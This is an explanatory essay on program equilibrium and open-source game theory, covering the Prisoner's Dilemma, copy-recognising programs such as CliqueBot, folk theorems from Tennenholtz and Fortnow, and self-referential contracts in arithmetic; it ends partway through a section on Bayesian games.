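# Program equilibrium and Löbian cooperation as contributions to game theory

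## Games between programs that can read each other

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory for games in which players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions themselves. Each program receives the text of the other programs as input and then picks an action for its player. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), about twenty years after the first paper on the idea. Later authors, including Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), call the field open-source game theory, after software whose source code anyone can inspect.

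One way for programs that can read each other to cooperate is Löbian cooperation, in which each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate and cooperates if it finds one. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 guarantees that both searches succeed.

The older concepts of game theory were developed without considering players who can inspect one another. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that these concepts may therefore be less relevant to AI agents that can obtain each other's source code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use "program" more broadly to mean any commitment device that the other side can inspect, such as the weights of an AI model, a company's bylaws or a constitution.

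### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A game in normal form consists of a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for every combination of actions. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Historians usually credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research organisation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners in separate cells and a prosecutor who invites each to confess (retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997).

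Each player either cooperates (C) by staying silent or defects (D) by confessing. In the one-shot version, they choose once, at the same time, and cannot make a binding agreement. The payoffs below are those that *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) calls traditional, with Player 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
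| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection gives player 1 a higher payoff in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and since the table is symmetric, the same holds for player 2. Player 1 does not have to guess what player 2 will do, or even know player 2's payoffs, to reach this conclusion.

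A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is optimal against the others. At (C, C), either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by switching. At (C, D) or (D, C), the player who cooperates can raise theirs from 0 to 1. At (D, D), switching lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0. Randomising does not add an equilibrium, since any chance of cooperating lowers a player's expected payoff whatever the other does. So (D, D) is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players prefer (C, C). Talking beforehand would not help, because each player would still get more by breaking a promise to cooperate.

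### What repetition makes possible

The usual way around this result is to have the same players repeat the game. Economists use two concepts to describe what the players can then achieve, and both also appear in the theory of program games.

A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it on average by some choice of actions, including random choices. If both toss a fair coin to choose an action, each expects (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the four cells of the table are the corners of a four-sided figure, and the feasible pairs fill it. Definitions differ on whether the players may coordinate their coin tosses. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) allow it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, but Tennenholtz does not. The feasible pairs are the same either way with the payoffs used here,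 but they can differ in other games.

The minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. If player 2 cooperates with probability q, player 1's best reply is to defect, which yields 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Player 2 can hurt player 1 most by setting q to zero, which leaves player 1 with 1. By symmetry, the minimax payoff in this Prisoner's Dilemma is 1 for each player. No equilibrium can give either player less, because a player who expected less would defect. This cuts off two corners of the four-sided figure, so one player can get at most 4⅓ if the other is to get at least 1.

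A folk theorem shows that every feasible payoff profile that gives each player at least the minimax payoff can arise in some equilibrium. The name dates from the 1950s, when game theorists knew such a result for repeated games but nobody had published it. In the version that Fudenberg and Maskin state, the game repeats forever, each player must get strictly more than the minimax payoff, and the players must not discount the future too heavily. In their proof, all players follow an agreed plan, and if one departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever.

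In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, let a payoff one round later count δ times as much as a payoff now, with δ between 0 and 1. Two players who always cooperate average 3 per round. A player who defects against this plan gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a weighted average of 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 5 − 4δ. This is no better than 3 when δ is at least one half, so moderately patient players can sustain cooperation by threat alone.

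Two limits of the theorem matter for what came later. First, it predicts little, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are countless mixtures of cooperation and defection. Second, it requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they both know, they will defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. In a game played only once, there is no later round in which to punish a defector.

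### The program game

A program can react to its opponent within a single encounter because it can read the opponent's text instead of waiting for an action. Tennenholtz gives the example of two programmers who must each decide whether to open private disk space to public use. Each wants the other's space open and their own closed, which makes the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each sends a program to a shared computer, and the programs determine whose space is opened.

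The formal definition turns the ordinary game, the base game, into a larger one. In the two-player form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the base game has a set of actions A and payoff functions u₁ and u₂. Both players choose from a set of programs, Σ. For any two programs p and q in Σ, write run(p, q) for the action that p outputs when it receives the text of q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, the computer runs each on the other, and the resulting pair of actions is

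(run(p, q), run(q, p)).

Player 1's payoff in the program game, U₁(p, q), is the value u₁ assigns to this pair of actions, and player 2's payoff, U₂(p, q), is the value u₂ assigns to it. The program game is also a normal-form game, with programs in place of actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair (p*, q*) such that U₁(p*, q*) ≥ U₁(p, q*) for every p in Σ, and U₂(p*, q*) ≥ U₂(p*, q) for every q in Σ. The definition therefore uses the same idea of rationality as Nash equilibrium. Tennenholtz's original definition covers any number of players and lets programs output probability distributions over actions as well as single actions.

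A deliberately crude program shows how the definition works. It searches the opponent's text for the word "defect", defects if it finds the word, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with a program that consists only of the instruction to cooperate, but defects against a copy of itself because its own text contains "defect". Two copies therefore earn 1 each. They are not in equilibrium, because either player could earn 3 by submitting the bare instruction to cooperate, or 5 by submitting "do the opposite of cooperating". The crude program fails because it responds to the opponent's wording, while its player's payoff depends on what the opponent does.

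If Σ includes the programs that ignore their input and always play the same action, then two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever else Σ contains. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium of the base game in which the players do not randomise is also the outcome of a program equilibrium. Letting programs read each other therefore preserves these equilibria and can add new ones. Tennenholtz proved, as part of a folk theorem for program games, that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

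The definition also requires every run to end in an action. If two programs each begin by running the other, neither run ever finishes. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by using a programming language without loops and penalising any player who submits a faulty program. Duclaux and colleagues require every program in Σ to halt on every program in Σ. Because this condition applies to the whole set, admitting one program may mean leaving out another. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions the further option of treating a program that never halts as having defected. Authors often let a program consult its own text too, but this is only a convenience, since a program can be written to reproduce its own text.

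The choice of Σ is part of the game's definition. A pair of programs is in equilibrium only relative to the alternatives in Σ, and a larger Σ gives each player more ways to deviate.

### Commitment and transparency

The change from actions to programs depends on two assumptions. First, players are bound by the programs they submit and cannot override them after the programs have read each other. Second, each program reads the program that the other player actually submitted.

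Without the first assumption, that programs bind the players, the usual argument for defection applies again. A player who has read the opponent's program but can still choose freely faces the same payoffs as before, so defection dominates. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same difficulty for players whose intentions are visible, since there seems to be no reason to expect a player to carry out an intention when ignoring it gives a higher payoff. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) describes a related point that the economist Thomas Schelling made about bargaining, that a commitment works if the party that made it cannot reverse it or would lose heavily by doing so. Binding programs also remove a weakness of the simplest threats in repeated games. Punishing a defector may hurt the punisher, who then has a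 reason not to do it, but a binding program carries out the punishment regardless.

The second assumption is transparency, meaning how much a program can observe of its opponent's program. With no transparency, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action, and the program game reduces to the base game. Duclaux and colleagues show that this also happens when programs are partly visible, if each player can always replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent and plays whichever action the player likes. A player can then gain by replacing a cooperative program with one that looks the same but defects, so the only equilibrium outcomes (again without randomising) are those of the base game. Cooperation between programs therefore requires a program to observe something that would be different if its opponent were going to defect.

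Both assumptions are strong, and the second is harder to meet outside a computer. Someone can publish one program and run another, and a company's bylaws may reveal little about what its managers do.

### Proof systems and Gödel numbers

One way to fix the fault in the crude program above is to have a program prove something about its opponent's behaviour. This requires a formal proof system, which consists of axioms, the sentences it starts from, and rules of inference, which derive new sentences from those already proved. An algorithm can decide whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof. The standard system for whole numbers is Peano Arithmetic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes. Its axioms govern zero, the step from a number to the next, addition, multiplication and the principle of induction (if 0 has a property, and each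 number passes it on to the next, then every number has it). A program can look for a proof by checking every string of symbols up to some length. This search always ends, though it may take impossibly long. If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences, then anything the program proves about its opponent is true. A failed search shows only that no proof exists within the limit. The proof may be longer, and by Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem any consistent system with enough arithmetic leaves some sentences neither provable nor refutable.

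Peano Arithmetic deals only with numbers, so its sentences can refer to programs and proofs only through a code that gives each text a number, called its Gödel number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* assigns 1 to the symbol "0" and 5 to "=", which turns the formula "0 = 0" into the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these as the exponents of the first three primes gives the formula's Gödel number, 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Because every number factors into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the formula from 2430. Proofs and programs are also texts, so they have Gödel numbers too. "x is the number of a proof of the sentence with number y" is then a statement of arithmetic that a calculation can check, and a sentence is provable if some such x exists. Arithmetic can also express that a certain program outputs C when it receives a certain text. A program can therefore search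 for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, even when the opponent is itself searching for proofs.

### Two questions

Bárász, Christiano and colleagues built agents of this kind in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The work began at a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held in Berkeley, California, in April 2013. Game theorists already knew from Tennenholtz's folk theorem, by then almost ten years old, that programs could cooperate in a one-shot game. Whether the provability-based agents changed game theory and economics depends on what the proofs achieve that simpler programs could not, and on whether economists had any use for it.

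The other question is whether the results about proofs hold for players that learn. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, observe that most models in the field use symbolic programs or proofs, while modern learning systems usually consist of long lists of continuously adjustable numbers. Such a system has no short text that states its decision rule, and training can change the rule. Language models learn in this way but can also write programs for others to read.

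## Programs that recognise their own copies, 1984 to 2009

Economists began writing about games between programs in the mid-1980s, about thirty years before *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* appeared. They came to the subject because game theory usually assumes that players are rational and know each other to be rational, but does not specify how a rational player works out what to do. To address this, Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, treated each player as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machines could exchange Gödel numbers before the game, so that each had a complete description of the other.

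### Players as Turing machines

Replacing players with machines also avoids a logical problem. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, shows that no game can both let the players see each other's strategies and allow every conceivable strategy. Suppose there were exactly ten strategies. A player who sees the opponent's strategy can choose C or D against each of the ten, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible strategies, so the list of ten was incomplete. Any longer list, even an infinite one, is also incomplete, because it omits the strategy "against any strategy s, do the opposite of what s does against itself". This strategy differs from each s on the list in how it plays against s.

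This argument fails for programs because finite texts can express only some of the conceivable plans. Someone could try to write the troublesome plan as a program that runs s on s and reverses the result. Given its own copy as input, that program would run itself on itself and never finish, so a game that requires programs to halt excludes it.

Binmore's machines had a similar difficulty, since two machines that simulate each other never finish. Binmore concluded from this that no player can be perfectly rational. *Robust Cooperation* points out that Binmore was also not convinced that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be rational, even when players exchange Gödel numbers. It quotes a passage in which Binmore objects to players who consider only the hypothesis that their opponents reason as they do. Binmore thought a rational player should also be able to exploit an opponent who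 plays badly.

That objection counts against an older argument for cooperation, which *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) traces to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in 1966. Rapoport suggested that two fully rational players in identical positions will reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. The only possible outcomes are then (C, C) and (D, D), and both players should choose C. The argument depends on the opponent being similar, but doesn't make clear how a player could know this.

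### CliqueBot

Howard, who taught at the London School of Economics, set aside the philosophical puzzles in Rapoport's argument and asked which program would do well in an imaginary tournament. Several copies of each program enter, and every player meets every other player once. The players wear masks, so they never recognise each other as individuals, but each receives the other's program. Howard credits the idea of showing players each other's programs to Binmore, who imagined players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads.

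Suppose five entrants always defect and five run a program that cooperates only with its own copies. Howard's payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. An entrant that always defects gets 1 from each of nine opponents, for a total of 9. An entrant that recognises its copies gets 2 from each of four copies and 1 from each of five defectors, for a total of 13. Defection still dominates cooperation as an action, but the program that always defects scores lower than the one that recognises its copies.

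Howard called this program MIRROR. Its current name, CliqueBot, comes from *Robust Cooperation*. As Howard's paper was about to go to print, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had found the same result in an unpublished paper of 1984, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". In pseudocode, the program is:

```
CliqueBot(opponent's text):
    if opponent's text = my own text:
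        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The second line is harder to write than it looks if the computer does not give a program its own text. CliqueBot cannot store a complete copy of itself for comparison, because the program must also contain the instructions that use the copy, which makes it longer than the copy. Instead, it can store only the instructions and use them twice, a technique that programmers call quining.

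Howard first describes the program in English. Part one is a set of instructions, and part two is the text of part one in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the opponent's text consists of the quoted words followed by the same words in quotation marks, and nothing else. Only an exact copy of the program passes this test. Howard also wrote a working version in BASIC, with 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines that store those instructions as data, and a final "END" line. It compares the first half of the opponent's program, line by line, with the stored data, and the second half with the same data marked as data.

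Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose player 2 submits CliqueBot. If player 1 does too, the texts match, both programs cooperate and player 1 gets 3. If player 1 submits any other program q, player 2's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects. Player 1 then gets 1 if q defects, 0 if q cooperates and something in between if q randomises. No deviation yields more than 1, and the same argument applies to player 2. The proof doesn't depend on how q works, so it holds whatever other programs the players can choose from. It also shows that CliqueBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

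Cooperation is a best choice in this equilibrium only because the programs bind the players. The argument for defection still applies to anyone who can choose an action after reading the opponent's program.

Howard considers the objection that two players with the same program are one individual, and so are not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. One reply is that a program could compare only the part of its opponent that deals with this game and cooperate if that part matched its own, even if the two programs differed in everything else. Howard also describes two programs, P and Q, each of which recognises the other but not itself. They cooperate with each other and defect against their own copies, which is hard to explain by saying that the players are identical.

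Biologists had discussed a similar idea, the "green-beard effect", in which a gene gives its carriers both a visible label and a tendency to help others with that label. A mutant can cheat by growing the beard without helping. CliqueBot is safe from this because the label it checks is the whole program, including the instructions that decide whether to cooperate. Howard thought it unlikely that animals recognise each other's genetic code directly. Wärneryd doubted that people could have evolved reliable signs of their intentions, because such signs, like green beards, can be faked. Binmore later called the belief in such signs the "transparent disposition fallacy". These doubts apply to people, whose decision rules are hidden, and don't affect the result for programs.

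### Why no program always finds the best reply

Copy recognition does not help a player who meets an unfamiliar program. Howard imagined a program on a fast computer that can work out what a slower opponent will do against it and then copy that action. The slower program does best to cooperate. If every program must stop eventually, a player can simulate N steps of the opponent's run, copy the resulting action, and defect if the run has not ended by then. A larger N lets the program predict more opponents, but some other program can always predict it, so no such program is better than all the others.

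Anderlini (1990), in *Some Notes on Church's Thesis and the Theory of Games*, proved the stronger result that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given what its opponent chooses, even if the opponents include only machines that optimise economically. Anderlini interprets this to mean that it is not always possible to decide whether a player is rational.

A small game in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 textbook on bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited abilities, shows how such a proof works. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

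| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays c** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Player 1's best reply to a is a, and the best reply to b is c. A machine that never stops counts as playing b. For any machine player 1 submits, player 2 can submit one that simulates what player 1's machine plays against it. If the result is a, player 2's machine plays b, and if the result is c, it plays a, so player 1's machine fails to play a best reply in both cases. Its only other option is b, which is never a best reply. Every machine player 1 might submit therefore fails to play a best reply against some opponent. Player 2's machine needs its own text to run the simulation, so the proof relies on the same technique as CliqueBot.

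Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, found that a program can act rationally when the games belong to a suitable class and the opponents also use rational algorithms, and that the result is a Nash equilibrium. Other classes of games and opponents also permit rational play, but each class requires a different algorithm.

These limits do not affect the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program that always defects gives the best reply to every action. Rubinstein distinguishes this rationality in choosing an action from rationality in choosing a machine. The textbook compares three reasons a player might give for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" fails as an algorithm because it does not settle whether two players who follow it both cooperate or both defect. "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect" requires each player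 to know intentions that depend on that player's own action. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" works, and CliqueBot implements it.

Rubinstein also extended the result to other games. His textbook calls an outcome enforceable if each player has an action that would keep the other from doing better than in that outcome. Every enforceable outcome is an equilibrium outcome of the game between machines, though Rubinstein left the proof to readers. He cautioned that the assumption that players know each other's algorithms is very strong, and he suggested that ordinary limits on time, memory and observation matter more for economics than the impossibility of a perfectly rational machine.

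### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The copy-recognising program was twenty years old and had already appeared in a textbook when Tennenholtz named program equilibrium in 2004. Tennenholtz turned the choice of program into a game with a precisely defined set of strategies, and proved a folk theorem that covers random choices and any number of players. The motivation came from computing, particularly software agents that act for people in online markets. Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both instructions for a computer to carry out and a file for other programs to read.

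Tennenholtz's loop-free language needs only assignments, "if" statements and comparisons between texts. He proves that in any game with finitely many players and actions, the payoffs attainable in program equilibrium are exactly the feasible payoffs that give each player at least their minimax payoff.

Tennenholtz proves that all these payoffs are attainable by having the players agree on a mix of actions for each of them and submit identical program texts containing the whole agreement. The text also lists, for each player, the actions the others can use to hold that player to the minimax payoff. Each copy can identify the player it is acting for and compares the other players' texts with its own. If all the texts are the same, it plays its part of the agreed mix. If player i's text differs, it plays its part in punishing player i. A player who deviates alone gets at most the minimax payoff,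 which is no more than the agreement offered, so nobody gains by deviating.

The theorem also allows very unequal agreements. Suppose that player 1 will always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while player 2 will cooperate half the time. Player 1 gets 3 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 1.5. Player 2 gets 3 or 5, which averages 4. Both players submit this program:

```
if the other player's text differs from my own text:
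    defect
else if I act for player 1:
    cooperate
else:
    cooperate with probability 1/2
```

Neither player gains by switching to a different program. If player 2 submits one that always defects, hoping to get 5, player 1's program sees that the text is different and defects too, so player 2 gets 1 instead of 4. If player 1 switches, player 2's program defects, and player 1 gets at most 1 instead of 1.5. The agreement could favour player 2 even more. If player 2 cooperated only a third of the time, player 1 would get exactly 1 and player 2 would get 4⅓. Player 1 would then do no better under the agreement than with the best alternative program, and no worse.

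No equilibrium can give player 1 less than 1, since player 1 can secure 1 by always defecting. In other two-player games, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each player has a mix of actions that guarantees the minimax payoff, whatever the other program does after reading that mix.

The proof resembles the one for repeated games, but punishment comes before the deviator has gained anything, so the players do not have to be patient. Like the theorem for repeated games, this theorem predicts little, since it does not determine which programs the players will choose.

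### Paying for computation and sharing a coin

Tennenholtz prevented endless runs by banning loops, which also excludes most ordinary programs. In a blog post, *Discounted Time* (2008), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow instead discounted computation time the way economists discount delay. Each step multiplies the value of an answer by δ = 1 − ε, so an answer that takes t steps keeps a share δᵗ of its value. Fortnow suggested an ε of about 10⁻¹². At that rate, a billion steps reduce the value by about 0.1 per cent, and a trillion steps reduce it by about 63 per cent.

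Fortnow's 2009 paper, "Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time", applied this idea to program games, with one discount rate for all players. Programs may now contain loops, but the payoff shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, so players have a reason to avoid programs that never finish. Copy recognition still works. Comparing two texts might take a few thousand steps, which would reduce the payoff by a few billionths of its value. A player who submitted a bare instruction to cooperate would avoid this small loss, but CliqueBot would defect against it and the player would get 0 instead of almost 3.

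Fortnow's paper also covers correlated play, in which the players coordinate their random choices, which Tennenholtz had left for further study. Coordination helps in the Battle of the Sexes. In Wärneryd's version, two players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose different actions, one gets 2 and the other gets 1, depending on who chose which. Players who toss separate coins will often choose the same action, so they can average at most 0.75 each if their expected payoffs are equal. If they use a shared coin toss to pick one of the two good outcomes, each averages 1.5.

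Wärneryd shows how players who can recognise each other's strategies can create such a coin themselves. In terms of programs, each player has two permitted texts, numbered 1 and 2, and picks one at random. The programs play the outcome that favours player 2 if the numbers match and the one that favours player 1 if they differ. Neither player can bias the result, because the other's pick is random. Against any other text, the programs choose an action that limits the deviator's payoff to at most 1. Kalai and co-authors proved a similar folk theorem for commitment devices in general.

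### One extra space

All these equilibria require the players to submit exact copies of an agreed text, or of one of a few agreed texts. Howard had already noticed the problem in 1988. If a programmer inserts extra spaces in one line of the self-recognising program and changes the stored data to match, the new version recognises its own copies but not the original, so each version cooperates with itself and defects against the other, although both follow the same rule. *Robust Cooperation* adds that two CliqueBots would also defect against each other if they used different Gödel numberings, and compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

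Differences in the programs' text can greatly reduce the players' payoffs. Suppose two players both intend to submit CliqueBot but have not agreed on the exact text, and each picks one of ten equally likely versions. They choose the same version one time in ten, so each can expect 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, barely more than the 1 from mutual defection. Neither player is exploited when the versions differ, since both programs defect. But the players have to solve a coordination problem before the game begins, and in Tennenholtz's theorem they must agree on how to divide the payoffs as well as on the exact text.

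A program could instead carry a list of approved program texts, but its author would need to know them all in advance and check that each cooperates in return. Howard's idea of comparing only the relevant part of each program allows more variation, though that part must still match exactly. Testing whether two programs behave alike would allow their texts to differ, but no algorithm can do this for every pair of programs in a general programming language.

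Wärneryd's analysis suggests that cooperation is possible without identifying exact copies if a player can observe that the opponent belongs to a class whose members all cooperate with one another, since the useful information is what the opponent will do when it meets a cooperator.

Researchers on AI decision theory discovered copy recognition independently. A post on one of their forums, *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"*, reports that its author found the work of Tennenholtz and Fortnow by accident. According to the post, academics had apparently not yet discovered Löbian cooperation. The basic program in Löbian cooperation, FairBot, looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, regardless of how the opponent's code is written.

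## Contracts that refer to other contracts, 2007 to 2017

Economists also approached the problem through contracts and laws that refer to one another, so that one party's commitment depends on what another party does or commits to. Pennsylvania exempts nonresident workers from its tax if their home state has a reciprocal agreement with it. Trade agreements such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) require countries to match each other's tariff cuts. Shops promise to match their competitors' prices.

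*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) uses the tax case to show why such commitments are hard to write down. If state B exempts state A's residents unconditionally, A has no reason to exempt B's residents in return. B therefore needs a law like A's, which exempts the residents of any state with a reciprocal law. A reciprocal law is then one that exempts the residents of states with a reciprocal law, so the definition refers to itself.

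Promises about actions can also conflict or fail to determine an outcome. In an example from *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), two retailers each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. As Rubinstein pointed out in his textbook, if both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma promise to match the other's action, their promises don't determine what they will do. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their promises.

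### Commitment devices

Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by having each player choose a commitment device from a fixed set. A device responds to the opponent's device, not to the action it produces. The model assigns one pair of actions to each pair of devices, so there is always exactly one outcome. A newspaper could apply the same rule by accepting only advertisements that determine a price when paired with any other permitted advertisement.

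In one of their examples, two divorcing spouses face a Prisoner's Dilemma and may hire lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Lawyers know each other's types. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does, so both spouses hiring one and cooperating is an equilibrium. The flexible lawyer behaves much like CliqueBot, but recognises a type of lawyer instead of an exact text.

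Kalai and colleagues also require commitment to be voluntary. For each action in the base game, a player must have a neutral device that always plays that action. The opponent's device must respond in the same way to all of a player's neutral devices, whichever action they play. A player can therefore always play the base game as it stands.

For every two-player game with finitely many actions, they construct one voluntary set of devices that has an equilibrium for each feasible pair of payoffs giving both players at least their minimax payoffs. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, theirs covers pairs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. The following game, also theirs, shows the difference.

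| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player's minimax payoff is 2. If the players randomise separately, the highest payoff they can both expect is 3⅛, which they get when each fights with probability 5/8. If a shared coin decides which of them relinquishes, each expects 5.

In the proof, a device consists of a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players submit the same plan, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part and use the remainder to choose an outcome. Suppose the plan has player 1 alone fight if the remainder is below 0.5, and player 2 alone fight otherwise. If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3, so player 1 fights and gets 10. If one player picks a number at random, the other cannot influence the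 odds.

If the plans differ, both devices play their fallback actions. Each player's fallback is drawn at random from the mix that holds the other to the minimax payoff, so a player who changes the plan has an expected payoff of at most 2. The devices cannot react to each other's fallback actions. If they could, a deviator could see which punishment was coming and choose the best reply to it. Plans refer only to outcomes, not to other devices, so there is no circularity.

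Kalai and colleagues present these devices as mathematical constructs and leave others to decide which are natural. They suggest a practical use for a coin like Wärneryd's, which depends on whether two numbers match. Two parents could settle custody of a child by each putting a number in a sealed envelope. They could even do this openly if each submitted a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, because in practice nobody else could work out how many primes it had until its owner revealed them.

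### Contracts written in arithmetic

Peters and Szentes circulated their paper for several years before publishing it in *Econometrica* (2012). They allow every contract that describes a function definable in first-order arithmetic, a language for making statements about whole numbers using addition, multiplication, equality, "and", "or", "not", "for every number" and "there is a number". Every contract has a Gödel number. A contract takes the numbers of the submitted contracts as input and gives the action its player must take, or a set of actions from which the player may choose later.

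A function is definable if some formula in the language is true of exactly the right pairs of inputs and outputs. Peters and Szentes illustrate this with the function that gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers. The formula is

(y = 0 or y = 1) and there is a number z such that 2z = x + y.

Let x be the number of the opponent's contract, and let y be 0 for defection and 1 for cooperation. If x is 2430, the formula is true for y = 0, because z can be 1215, and false for y = 1, because 2431 is odd. The formula describes a contract that defects against contracts with even numbers and cooperates with the rest. The contract is pointless, but it shows how a short formula can determine what a player does against every possible text, including nonsense.

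To write a reciprocal contract, Peters and Szentes begin with a template that has a blank, marked x:

*Cooperate if the other contract is the text that results from writing the number x into the blank of text number x. Otherwise defect.*

The template also has a Gödel number, g, and writing g into the blank completes the contract. The completed contract cooperates with the text that results from writing g into the blank of text number g. Text number g is the template, so the result is the completed contract itself. This is CliqueBot again, with the template providing the self-reference that quining provided in Howard's BASIC program.

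Peters and Szentes use such contracts to prove a folk theorem for games of complete information, where everyone knows everyone's payoffs, with any number of players. Leaving random choices aside, a combination of actions is an equilibrium outcome exactly when it gives each player at least their minimax payoff. Each contract specifies which contract every player should submit, and punishes a lone deviator as Tennenholtz's programs do. No equilibrium can give a player less than their minimax payoff, because any player can submit a contract that leaves all their actions open and then choose the best reply.

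A second use of self-reference is to show that players gain nothing by tailoring a punishment to the deviator's contract. Szentes (2015), in *Contractible contracts in common agency problems*, sketches the argument for two players. Suppose that for every punishment player 2's contract might impose, there is some commitment that player 1 could never combine with that punishment. Player 1 could then submit a contract with the instruction "find the punishment that player 2's contract imposes on this contract, and make the commitment that cannot go with it". The punishment and the commitment would occur together, which is a contradiction. At least one punishment must therefore be compatible with every commitment player 1 could make, so player 1 can always choose the best reply to that punishment.

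### Definability is not provability

Peters and Szentes preferred definable functions to Turing machines because a machine may never stop. A definable function always has a value, since every statement of arithmetic is either true or false, even if no algorithm can find out which. A court might therefore be unable to work out what some contracts require. The contracts in Peters and Szentes's equilibria do not have this problem, because they only compare numbers, which a computer can do.

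The logic in their paper consists of definability in first-order arithmetic, Gödel coding, and writing a text's number into the text itself. They do not use Löb's theorem, which is about provability, or any formula about what a system can prove. What a contract requires depends on which statements are true, and nobody has to search for a proof. The usual proof of Löb's theorem also relies on a sentence that refers to itself through its own number, so the two lines of work share this tool.

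In the 2009 version, Peters and Szentes give another reason for preferring definable functions. A definable contract, they write, can cooperate with every contract that describes the same function as a given contract c, however those contracts are worded. That would solve CliqueBot's problem of not cooperating with a copy of itself that has an extra space.

However, this claim conflicts with a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. For any arithmetical statement S, a player can write the contract "do what c does if S is true, and the opposite if S is false". This contract describes the same function as c exactly when S is true. A formula that picked out every contract equivalent to c could therefore be used to pick out every true statement of arithmetic, which Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do. This does not affect the folk theorem, because its contracts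 only compare numbers.

A weaker version of the idea does work. A formula can pick out the contracts that a particular proof system proves equivalent to c, because checking a proof is a calculation. Peters and Szentes did not develop this version, which would have brought provability into their model.

Tarski's limit also prevents the retailers' problem from arising in the model. If contracts could determine what any other contract does, one player could submit "do what the other contract does" and the other could submit "do the opposite", leaving no consistent outcome.

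### When players have private information

Peters and Szentes mainly study Bayesian games, in which players have private information, called their type. They compare contracts to a central designer who asks the players for their types and then tells them what to do. In one example, each player goes left or right. Only player 1 knows the type, which is "left" or "right" with equal probability. If the type is "left", the payoffs are as follows.

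| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes left** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1 goes right** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 |

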